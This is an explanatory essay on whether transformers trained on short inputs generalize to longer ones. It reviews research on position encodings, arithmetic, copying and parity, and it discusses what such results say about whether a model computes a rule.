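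Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. The best models went from 92% to 100% on sorting and from 62% to 95% on reversing a string. On binary addition, the best result rose only from 54.3% to 64.5% of symbols correct, where guessing yields 50%, and parity stayed near chance. Unfamiliar positions therefore explain only part of the failure on addition. A likely reason for the small gain is that random gaps preserve the order of the digits but destroy the exact distances a model could use to match them.

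The method also needs a maximum length, chosen before training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed that limit by drawing random fractions between 0 and 1 in training and spacing the tokens evenly over the same range in testing. Their model with sinusoidal vectors still copied about 80% correctly on inputs twice the training length, while the model without an encoding copied about 20% correctly at one and a half times the training length. Across six tasks, their method did at least as well as no encoding, so the 2023 result no longer supports a general recommendation to omit the encoding. Accuracy still declined as inputs grew.

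### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou and colleagues were the first to get standard transformers to add numbers much longer than those in training. They trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. When adding 100-digit numbers, their best model got every digit of the answer right more than 98% of the time.

The recipe had four parts. They reversed the numbers, drew random positions as Ruoss and colleagues had done, and put a letter in front of each digit to mark its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. They also used an encoding called FIRE, which adds to each score the bias

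$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1)$$

where $f$ is a small learned network and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction compares the distance with the length of the text so far. It stays between 0 and 1 for inputs of any length, so $f$ never has to handle a value outside that range.

With the other encodings tested, including no encoding at all, accuracy declined visibly beyond 60 digits. The letters mattered even more, because without them every encoding failed on longer numbers, and some models couldn't add even 40-digit numbers, a length they had been trained on.

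The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs. All ten models fitted the training data almost perfectly and made no errors on new sums within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely.

### Labels for place value

The letters double the length of the text, and the model has to output them along with the digits. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) puts the same information into the encoding instead. Its Abacus method gives each digit a learned vector for its place within its own number, so all units digits share one vector and all tens digits share another.

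In training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, the same for every number in the sum, so that the vectors for high places are trained too. The sum of two 20-digit numbers can have 21 digits, so the highest label in training is 120. The longest numbers McLeish and colleagues report adding successfully also have 120 digits, six times the training length. They acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the labels it has trained. One can, however, train more labels.

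On sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with these labels averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs. A version that ran its layers more than once and fed the input back in averaged 99.1%. Results on sorting were mixed. The models were trained on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, accuracy was 69% with the labels and 55% with FIRE, but when the lists grew to 30 numbers, it was 10% with the labels and 21% with FIRE. Labels for a digit's place help when numbers get longer, but there is no reason they should help with longer lists.

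Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed a similar method independently. They gave matching digits the same position number, starting from a random value. For 653 + 49, with a zero added to the shorter number and the answer reversed, the positions could be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

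With these positions, one-layer models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers with a median exact-match accuracy above 95% across eight runs. The range grew with the training length. Models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, and models trained on up to 20 reached 135. Cho and colleagues could not test beyond 200 digits because of the highest position number they allowed.

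They examined the attention of a one-layer model, trained on numbers of up to five digits, as it added six-digit numbers. The layer had two heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. When the model produces the 7 in the example above, one head attends to the 6 and the 0 in the hundreds column, which have position 6 and add up to 6. The other head attends to the three tokens with position 7, which are the 5 and the 4 in the tens column and the 0 that the model has just written under them. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the model wrote 0, a carry must have come in and made 10, so another carry goes out. Adding this outgoing carry to the 6 gives 7. The same two steps work for every column.

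Cho and colleagues also proved that this design has plenty of room. If each token's vector contains $d$ numbers, with $d$ at least 21, a suitable one-layer, two-head transformer can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits. With $d = 37$ that is already 1,022 digits. Without any position information, by contrast, a one-layer transformer can't distinguish the orders in which the same digits might appear, and the best possible accuracy on three-digit sums is 6.2%.

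### Copying by looking up the context

Copying has the same difficulty. The next letter to copy is about one string length back, so the distance changes with the length of the string. But a model can avoid counting by finding the last few letters it wrote in the input and outputting the letter that follows them.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) designed a position encoding for copying, called Hard-ALiBi. Some heads attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to the whole input with no position encoding. A 160-million-parameter transformer with Hard-ALiBi, trained on random strings of up to 50 tokens, copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. Transformers with rotary encoding did much worse than those with ALiBi or no position encoding.

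Jelassi and colleagues think such length tests can reveal whether a model has learned the correct copying operation or some other function. By that standard, the model had learned to copy. But when they put repeated stretches in the strings, its accuracy began to fall once those stretches reached five tokens. If "abcde" occurs twice in the input, followed first by "f" and then by "q", the last five letters no longer determine the next one.

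Random strings rarely expose this weakness. By a formula that Jelassi and colleagues derive, the chance that a random string of 1,000 letters contains a repeated stretch of five letters is less than $1000^2/26^5$, or about 8%. The model thus passed a test at twenty times its training length with a procedure that isn't copying. Repetition revealed this, so success on longer inputs can be as misleading as failure about what a model computes.

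Large commercial models have a similar weakness. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy strings of two symbols that were well within their maximum input length. Accuracy fell as the strings grew, often to well below 50%, and was lower for strings with more exact repetition. Wen and colleagues also found that a small transformer with rotary encoding mixed two methods. Some heads attended to the markers around the string, as a model would if it were computing positions, and others matched similar stretches of text.

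They then gave each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each letter is directly below its original, however long the string is. A one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings 1,000 times as long without error. When another symbol replaced the line break, the model lost most of this advantage.

Guo and colleagues trained models with the standard encodings on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many repetitive ones, some made of a single letter. They then tested the models on repetitive strings no longer than those in training. The table shows the share of strings just under 2,000 letters long that the models copied exactly, averaged over three runs.

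| Encoding | Random letters | Long repeated runs | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotary | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Value rotation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Their own method, value rotation, also rotates the information that attention brings back, by an angle that depends on how far away the attended token is, whereas rotary encoding only changes which tokens receive attention. The first layer has four heads, whose rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Each head attends to a marker at the start of the input or of the copy, and the angle gives the remainder when the distance from that marker is divided by the head's period. For the 23rd letter, the remainders are 3, 2, 1 and 10. To copy that letter, the second layer attends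 to the place in the input with the same four remainders, regardless of the surrounding letters.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5005$ have the same four remainders when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13, but distances 5,005 apart, such as 23 and 5,028, do. Between lengths 2,008 and 5,000, the models copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.6% of strings with long repeated runs. At length 5,008, the first length tested above 5,005, these figures were 0.35% and 25%, and they soon fell almost to zero. The models sometimes still copied strings of a single letter correctly, because confusing two positions doesn't change the output if both contain the same letter.

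This failure is as abrupt as any in the earlier sections, but it resembles an adding machine running out of wheels. It comes at a length of 5,005, a limit set by the design, rather than at 2,000, where the training data stopped. We can calculate that limit before training, and the errors are what we would expect from a correct procedure whose addresses have started to repeat. McLeish and colleagues' models also had a limit that depended on their supply of labels. One reason not to blame a resource limit was that transformers fail just past their training length, but not all of them do.

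### Changes before and after training

Cho and colleagues' 200-digit adder started from random parameters and trained with the new labels in place. Its success shows that sums of up to 30 digits contain enough information to learn the column rule, given help with matching. It doesn't show whether the models that failed had learned the same rule and lacked only good labels, or had learned a set of special cases that happens to work on short numbers.

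A change made after training, like He and Wu's enlargement of their machine's memory, would be better evidence about the original model. One such change is position interpolation, which scales the positions of a long input to fit the range seen in training. If a model trained on 40 tokens receives 80, their positions become 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 40. Shimizu and colleagues tried this on copying without further training, and it did poorly.

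That result is weak evidence about what the model had learned. Squeezing the positions halves every distance, so even a model that copied correctly by looking 30 places back would now find the wrong letter. Success would have been much more informative, because relabelling the positions is unlikely to give a model a rule it lacked.

Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, came closer to using what the failed model had learned. Their standard transformer got every sum right at six digits, about the longest in its training data, and none right at ten. Its attention went to the right digits up to the training length and to the wrong ones beyond it. They then built the correct pattern for longer numbers out of the model's own attention, in a procedure they call attention bias calibration:

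1. Run the trained model on short sums and average its attention scores.
2. Look for straight lines of high scores in the resulting grid of output and input positions, such as diagonals.
3. Extend these lines to the size of a longer sum, and block attention everywhere else.
4. Train another model on the same short sums, with the extended pattern added to its attention scores.

The second model got 99.8% of 60-digit sums right. So the first model's attention on short sums contained enough information to find the right digits in long sums, once somebody had extended the pattern. This makes it much less likely that the first model had memorized unrelated special cases.

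But the researchers chose to continue the lines straight, and that choice did not come from the model. Kripke's sceptic would point out that lines bending at the eighth digit would have fitted the short sums equally well. The second model also learned arithmetic from scratch. Testing whether the first model could already add the digits of a long number would require giving it the extended pattern without further training.

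The original models' mistakes are more direct evidence. When Zhou and colleagues' models added digits next to the right ones, they were apparently still doing addition. This favours the view that such models have learned how to add a column but lack a reliable way to match the digits that belong in it.

Whether they then lack part of the rule depends on how they match digits at shorter lengths. A model could have learned to look back $2n+1$ positions for numbers of any length $n$, but do so inaccurately when $n$ is large. Or it could have learned a separate distance for each length, such as 11 positions for five-digit numbers and 13 for six-digit numbers. Both models could fail abruptly at seven digits, even though the first has a general method and the second has learned no distance for that length. Miller and Chomsky would have said that the second model needs further instruction, which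 is hard to call a shortage of memory.

### Whether column labels do part of the adding

Someone doing a long sum on paper starts by lining up the numbers. Column labels do this step for the model. Before the network processes anything, a program written by people who know how addition works finds where each number begins and counts its digits. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they inject the known structure of the task. They also make the stronger claim that their work is a way to make a transformer truly understand that structure.

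One could object that a network with such labels doesn't add on its own, because it maps labelled digits to labelled digits and the labelling program does the rest. Matching the digits was the hardest part for models, so the labels supply much of the solution. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can't be designed for tasks whose structure nobody knows in advance.

But the same objection would apply to an adding machine. We say that it adds, even though its user enters each digit in the right column and the machine never has to work out which digits belong together. With the labels, the network still has to learn from examples what two digits and a carry add up to, and when to carry.

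So a network with column labels can reasonably be said to compute addition for numbers written in labelled columns. This doesn't show that a network given plain text does too. Each Abacus label has its own learned vector, so a new label is useless until it has been trained. The rotations used by Guo and colleagues come from a formula and need no training, but extending their range from 5,005 to 85,085 by adding a period of 17 would require another head, which would have to learn to attend to the markers.

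### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting parameters with five orders of the same data. Accuracy on long sums varied greatly with the order, though some starting parameters worked well with nearly every order. McLeish and colleagues summarize that one run could be almost perfect at 100 digits while another scored zero at 90.

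These models are a real case of the problem Kripke's sceptic invented. They had the same design, learned from the same sums and gave the same correct answers up to 40 digits, but computed different functions on longer sums.

All the runs had the same number of layers, position encoding and numerical precision. If one of them adds 100-digit numbers, this design is sufficient, so a limit built into it can't explain why another run scores zero. The weaker run could still have learned a correct procedure with attention slightly too diffuse for long inputs, which would be a resource limit acquired in training.

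The wrong answers help to decide between these explanations. Zhou and colleagues found that, excluding two runs with accuracy near zero, more than 90% of the wrong totals at 100 digits had only one wrong digit. A model that gets 99 digits right and one wrong very probably has a procedure that works for long numbers but occasionally makes a mistake. The two excluded runs may have learned something else, but we can't determine what from their exact-match scores alone.

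Reporting only the best run measures what a design can learn. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs will include at least one success about 65% of the time, although most of the models fail. For example, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains on inputs of up to size 32, tests up to 256, and credits each design with the longest range that any of its five runs reached. This is a sensible way to test theories about what transformers can learn. But a claim that a given model computes addition needs evidence about that model, because another run of the same training program may produce a model that doesn't.

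## Whether a transformer can hold the rule for every length: parity

Parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so a model doesn't have to line up columns as it does in addition. In Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, random positions brought sorting to 100% but left parity near chance, which suggests that unfamiliar positions aren't the main difficulty with parity. Several theorists have looked for the cause in attention. Because attention takes an average, each bit has less effect on the result as the string grows, yet flipping any one bit changes the parity. A transformer may therefore be unable to compute parity for strings of every length.

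### One bit among many

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that changing one of $n$ input symbols changes a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by $n$. Hahn proved this by tracing the effect of the changed symbol through the layers.

1. With fixed parameters, attention scores stay between some limits $-A$ and $A$. A token gets the most weight when its own score is $A$ and all the others are $-A$, so its weight is at most
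$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$
For $A = 1$, that is 45% when $n = 10$ and 0.7% when $n = 1{,}000$.
2. In the first layer, the vector at the changed symbol's own position may change a lot. The other positions receive the change only through attention, so their vectors change by an amount of order $1/n$.
3. In the next layer, each of these positions takes in a small share of the one large change and an average of the many small ones. Both are of order $1/n$, and so is their sum.
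4. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Extra layers make the constant larger, but their number doesn't grow with $n$.

In the simplest case, the model spreads attention evenly over the bits and obtains the share of ones. Changing a single 0 to a 1 always flips the right answer, but it changes this share less in a longer string. Going from five ones to six in a 10-bit string moves the share from 0.5 to 0.6, while going from 500 to 501 in a 1,000-bit string moves it only from 0.500 to 0.501.

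Suppose a positive output means "odd" and a negative one means "even". Flipping one bit changes the right answer, so it must move the output across zero. The output can therefore never be further from zero than the constant divided by $n$. If the constant is 10, the output can reach 1 for a 10-bit string, which gives the right answer a probability of 73%. For a 1,000-bit string, the output can reach only 0.01, which gives a probability of 50.25%.

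This limits only the model's confidence. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of just 50.25% is still right every time if it always outputs the more probable answer. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation. Hahn proved such a limit for hard attention, in which each position draws only on the token with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the bits can direct every layer's attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others. In a long enough string, some bits then don't affect the output, although flipping any one of them changes the parity. Language models use soft attention, which this stronger result doesn't cover.

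### A parity transformer built by hand

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose the parameters of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity at every length. Let $k$ be the number of ones and $n$ the number of tokens, counting the marker at position 0.

1. The first layer attends equally to all tokens and so obtains $k/n$.
2. The small network that follows compares $k/n$ with $i/n$, which the position encoding supplies at each position $i$. It flags the one position where $i = k$.
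3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their results shows whether the flagged position is odd or even.

The input 0 1 1 0 1 has three ones, so the network flags position 3 and answers "odd". The bit at position 3 doesn't matter, because the network uses positions only to measure the number of ones.

When $n$ is even, the final output is

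$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $c = 1$, the output is about 0.015 away from zero for 10 tokens and 0.0000015 for 1,000. The right answer gets a probability of 50.4% in the first case and 50.00004% in the second. This agrees with Hahn's bound, and the network is still always right. Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and found no errors.

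They also showed that layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can magnify these tiny differences enough to make the network's confidence as high as desired. Implementations add a small constant in this step to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the confidence again.

*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction with three layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer is not enough, and gives a four-layer transformer that needs neither layer normalization nor a position encoding that depends on the string's length, such as $i/n$. So some soft-attention transformers can represent parity.

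Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity from examples, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding as their own network. They also tried many other settings without success. To see why, they varied the single parameter that produces $k/n$. Its correct value is 1, and small changes from that value made the error swing rapidly up and down.

If the parameter is 1.01 instead of 1, the network looks for position $1.01k$ instead of $k$. With three ones that is 3.03, which is close enough to 3. With 100 ones it is 101, so the network outputs "odd" when it should output "even". On a long string, this network would be right up to 49 ones, wrong from 51 to 149, and right again from 151. A training program that adjusts the parameter in small steps gets contradictory signals about whether to raise or lower it.

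### Why training misses the solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, showed that any transformer for parity has this fragility. Their argument uses a function's sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For 0 1 1 0 1, flipping any of the five bits changes the parity, so the sensitivity is 5. Majority, which is true when most bits are ones, has a sensitivity of 3 on this string because only flipping a 1 would change the answer. Averaged over all strings of length $n$, sensitivity is $n$ for parity, on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, and 1 for the function that returns the first bit.

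Hahn and Rofin proved that a random shift, however small, in all the parameters of a transformer that computes parity can be expected to change its outputs substantially once strings are long enough. The theorem requires the network's vectors to be large relative to its number of layers, as they are in practice. The solutions for parity are therefore isolated points, and training that comes close to one without reaching it exactly produces a model that fails on long strings. The theorem doesn't imply this for majority, which transformers learn well.

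To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained separate models for each string length from 4 to 30 and measured how much the outputs changed when they added small random noise to the parameters. For parity, the change grew steadily with length. For majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits, the change was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

The theorem concerns the limit of very long strings. It explains why a transformer that comes close to computing parity can't stay close as strings keep getting longer, but it doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will fail, so it doesn't explain a collapse five bits past the training length. It also covers only transformers in which every position can draw on the whole input, whereas in most language models a position can draw only on earlier ones.

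### Short programs

A conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, applies to that case. It uses RASP, a programming language whose lines each describe an operation a transformer layer can perform. RASP programs contain no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a stricter version meant to contain only what transformers learn easily. Its numbers are small integers, and a program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

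Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits it. They offer the conjecture as a way to predict results and don't claim that the trained network runs the program.

Copying a string of distinct letters has a short program, because a model can look up the last letter it wrote. Sorting has a one-line program. Finding the most frequent symbol and counting from one number to another also have short programs, and models trained on these four tasks did well on longer inputs.

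No one has found such a program for parity. Going through the bits one at a time needs a loop, and adding them up to check whether the total is even needs numbers that grow without limit. Ordinary addition needs calculations with positions. On both parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than the training inputs.

Addition also shows that the training data matter. If a label marks each digit's place, a RASP-L program can write the total from the left, but the program is long because a carry can travel from the last column to the first, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Random sums seldom contain long carries, and models trained on random sums failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues chose training sums so that carries of every length were equally common, models of the same design succeeded. The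 design was therefore adequate, but the random sums had allowed the earlier models to learn something simpler.

### What the C-RASP framework proves

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program can do a task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* uses a related language, C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and can add, subtract and compare such counts. A program for majority counts the ones and zeros and compares the totals. Programs can also check what is a fixed distance back, and whether a position is even, for example.

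The main theorem is about an idealized learner that is given the correct answer to every input up to length $n/2$. Among the transformers that fit all these answers, it selects one that is nearly as simple as possible, with few layers and heads, low precision and small parameters. If the function has a C-RASP program, then from some $n$ onwards the selected transformer is correct on every input up to length $n$. The proof works because only finitely many procedures lie below a given level of complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough to include that mistake. The learner can eliminate quus-like rivals this way only because it selects for simple transformers.

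Parity has no C-RASP program, but there is one for the closely related task of deciding whether a string of only a's has even length. That program only has to check whether the last position is even. In a bit string, the 1s can be anywhere, so the position of the last 1 doesn't determine how many there are.

The framework also excludes copying arbitrary strings and adding $n$-digit numbers. In the transformers it describes, all the information from the first half of an input that is used to process the second half fits into a summary whose size grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Copying 1,000 arbitrary bits requires 1,000 bits of information, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. For such functions, the learner must keep choosing transformers with more layers, more heads, higher precision or larger parameters as inputs grow. The theory covers only models with learned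 absolute position vectors or no position vectors, so it doesn't conflict with the success of column labels.

The theorem guarantees success where a program exists but doesn't say what happens where none does. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting failure in those cases. If training tends to find simple solutions, it won't find one that has to become more complex with length when a simpler one already fits the short inputs.

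The experiments support this. The researchers trained models on inputs up to length 50 and tested them at lengths 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that the other four have none. Models succeeded on the 13 with programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports success on a larger collection of languages that have programs, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far.

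### How long the training strings must be

"From some $n$ onwards" leaves open how large $n$ has to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026) that no general method can calculate this value.

If such a method existed, it would take the size of two C-RASP programs and give a length $N$ such that the programs, if they differ at all, differ on some string no longer than $N$. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any equation in whole numbers, built from additions and multiplications, into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution. This program differs from one that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution, so checking all strings up to length $N$ would reveal whether it has one. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation, so the method can't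 exist. The result applies even to two-layer transformers, provided that they don't round the numbers inside attention to a fixed precision.

If precision is also fixed inside attention, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. A one-layer transformer that stores numbers in $p$ bits can accept exactly those strings that contain at least $2^p$ a's. For $p = 20$, it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects everything on all strings with fewer than 1,048,576 a's. This illustrates the point made by Kripke's sceptic that a finite set of answers is compatible with more than one rule.

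*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, from October 2026, adds how many training strings are needed. As explained earlier, two transformers of the kind it studies agree everywhere if they agree on all inputs up to a certain length $C$. With $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$, over an alphabet of $s$ symbols, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* proves that the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

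$$\frac{\text{constant}}{N \cdot a_C(K)}$$

where $a_C(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. If $K$ is less than $C$, this chance is zero and there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. Take two symbols and $C = 20$. Training strings of length 20 give $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million, while strings of length 40 give 56%. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000.

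These guarantees assume that some transformer of the kind in question computes the function, but none computes parity. The October paper considers transformers with fixed precision throughout and no position encoding. Li and Cotterell had shown that these can recognize only what an automaton that never returns to a state it has left can recognize. An automaton for parity has to switch between "odd" and "even" at every 1, so these transformers cannot represent parity, and no amount of training data would change that. The hand-built network can compute parity only because it keeps unlimited precision. If it stored its output to six decimal places, the output would round to zero at 2,000 tokens.

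### Length or the number of ones

Researchers usually test parity on random strings, in which about half the bits are ones. Longer strings therefore tend to contain more ones, and a drop in accuracy could come from either the length or the number of ones. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) separated the two and found that their trained models could handle strings longer than those in training, but not strings with more ones than any in training. Anil and colleagues had already found that their models failed on an unfamiliar number of ones even though every string had 30 bits.

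Chiang and Cholak started from a network that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986. One unit responds if the input contains at least one 1, another if it contains at least two, and so on. The network adds the responses of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units. With three ones it gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means "odd". A network with 20 units gives the right output for up to 20 ones. With more than 20, all the units respond, so the sum is always 0 and the output is always "even".

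The restricted function that such a network computes is

$$\text{parity}_{20} = \{\,(x,\ \text{parity of } x) : x \text{ contains at most 20 ones}\,\}$$

Unlike $\text{add}_{40}$, this function is defined for strings of every length. Its domain includes a 1,000-bit string with five ones but not a string of 21 ones. Saying that the network "computes parity up to 20 bits" would leave out most of what it can do.

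### Networks that take more steps on longer inputs

Shaw and colleagues also wrote a program that compiles hand-written rules into the parameters of a transformer. One of their examples computes parity for any number of ones by reusing a single layer. Every position starts with its own bit. In each round, the next position combines its bit with its left neighbour's result, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For 1 0 1, the second position becomes 1 after one round and the third becomes 0 after two, so the number of ones is even. A string of $N$ bits takes $N-1$ rounds.

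A transformer that reuses its layers in this way is called a looped transformer. It handles longer strings by running more rounds with the same parameters. This version does number its positions, and whoever compiles it has to fix the highest number in advance. Shaw and colleagues wrote the rule themselves, so their work shows that a looped transformer can represent it but not whether one would learn it from examples.

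Recurrent networks, an older design, read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. For parity, the state only has to flip at each 1, and a flip at the thousandth step changes it as much as a flip at the first. Hahn and Rofin note that such networks learn parity easily from short strings and then handle longer ones. Wei's cellular automaton did the same for addition. Ito and colleagues (2026) report a network with only 280 parameters that learns exact evaluation at any length. The difficulty is therefore specific to networks that average over the whole input in a fixed number of layers.

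### Whether an impossibility proof settles what a model computes

Suppose a transformer trained on strings of up to 20 bits computes their parity but fails at 25 bits. Usually, the model can represent parity at the length where it fails but did not learn it. Hahn points out that for any given length, some transformer is perfect on all shorter inputs, and Hahn and Rofin trained transformers that computed parity for strings of exactly 25 bits. Some transformers provably can't represent parity for every length, but that limit would matter at some much greater length that the model never comes close to handling.

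A model may also have *learned the rule up to a bound*, as the hand-built network with its parameter at 1.01 has. It uses the right procedure, counting the ones and checking whether the count is even, but its count drifts. Its errors would show this, because it would be wrong on every string with between 51 and 149 ones, and reversing those answers would make them all correct. The network with 20 units would instead answer "even" for every string past its limit. A model that guesses might have the same average accuracy on random strings, so telling these cases apart requires breaking accuracy down by number of ones.

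Whether the proofs show that a transformer "does not compute parity" depends on whether the phrase refers to strings of every length. If it does, a proof that a given network must fail on long enough strings settles the question without any test. The obvious objection is that every finite device, including a pocket calculator, also fails on long enough inputs.

The reply that every physical machine is finite is weaker for parity than it looks. A light switch that someone flips once for every 1 computes parity with two states, so its size doesn't limit the length of the string. It will eventually wear out, but not because of anything specific to parity. A calculator's size does limit addition, because it has to hold all the digits at once. A transformer also needs more memory for longer strings, but each new token supplies it. The transformer's problem with parity comes from its design rather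 than its finite size. It averages over tokens and has no way to keep the effect of one bit from shrinking as the string grows.

Miller and Chomsky's test for a resource limit gives different results for the networks in this section. The hand-built transformer can handle longer strings if it stores numbers more precisely, and the looped one can if it runs for more rounds. Neither needs new information about parity, so both can fairly count as computing parity within limits. The network with 20 units, however, needs another unit, with its own parameters, for each additional 1. An impossibility proof doesn't distinguish between these cases, because all three networks are limited when precision, rounds and units are fixed.

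The trained models for which there is evidence look more like the network with separate units. Anil and colleagues' models failed even on strings with fewer ones than in training. A drifting counter or a fading signal should do better on those strings. "Parity of 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones" therefore describes these models better than "parity, within limits".

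## Whether more working memory restores correct answers

Miller and Chomsky's device F needs only more working space to do more arithmetic, whereas device F\* needs a new design. To test which device a failing network resembles, researchers can enlarge its memory after training, leave its parameters unchanged, and rerun the inputs it got wrong. They have done this with a few networks that have a separate memory. A standard transformer has no separate memory, so the nearest equivalent is to let it write down intermediate results and read them back.

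### Ten times the memory slots

The differentiable neural computer is an older design that combines a small network, the controller, with a table of memory slots. At each step, the controller reads an input symbol, writes to some slots and reads from others, using attention to choose among them. The number of slots isn't a trained parameter, so an experimenter can swap in a larger table without retraining.

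Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, trained these computers on sequences of 5 to 15 items with 50 memory slots, then gave them 500 slots. They compared an ordinary controller with a constrained one. The constraints kept the controller's internal state within a narrow range and rewarded it for returning to earlier states. They hoped the controller would then loop, as a program does when it repeats the same instructions for each item, instead of drifting into states that never occurred in training.

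The table shows the longest input on which the median of ten runs got more than 95% of the output right.

| Task | Ordinary, 50 slots | Ordinary, 500 slots | Constrained, 50 slots | Constrained, 500 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 23 | 10 | 48 | 15 |
| Copying | 17 | 10 | 39 | 150 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 20 | 37 | 250 |
| Adding pairs of bits | 40 | 60 | 41 | 400 |

The last task has no carries, so it is much easier than adding two numbers. With 50 slots, both kinds of controller solved it up to about the same length. With 500 slots, one kind reached length 60 and the other reached length 400. The scores with 50 slots did not show this difference, which is what Miller and Chomsky would have expected of devices F\* and F.

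Extra memory made the ordinary controllers worse at three of the four tasks. Spare memory shouldn't harm a controller that computes the task, and Ofner and Kern conclude that these controllers had largely learned a strategy that depends on the size of the memory. Some runs with an ordinary controller did benefit from the extra slots, so the design allowed a better strategy, but training seldom produced it.

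The figure for constrained sorting is a little misleading. With a threshold of 95%, the controller counts as failing from length 15 onwards, but its median accuracy dropped only to about 90% and stayed there until the 500 slots were almost full. It evidently has some method that works for sorting hundreds of items, even if it makes errors.

### Positions and matches

He and Wu have a theory of why some learners can use a larger memory and others can't. They describe two learners that reverse a string. One stores each symbol under its position and looks up those positions when it answers. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, it has never seen the label "position 41", so its training doesn't determine what it does there.

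The other learner has a counter, which it raises by one for each symbol it receives. At each step of its answer, it outputs the symbol it received when the counter last had its current value, then lowers the counter by one. After 1 0 0 the counter is at 3, so the learner outputs the third symbol, then the second, then the first, which gives 0 0 1.

The counter also reaches new values on longer strings, but this learner's decisions depend only on whether the present value is the same as an earlier one. He and Wu use *coordinate* for a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, and *coincidence* for the fact that two things are or aren't the same.

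At any moment, the second learner is either receiving input or answering, the symbol it receives is 0 or 1, and the symbol it finds is 0 or 1. Strings of two symbols already produce all eight combinations, so a string of 500 symbols contains no new ones.

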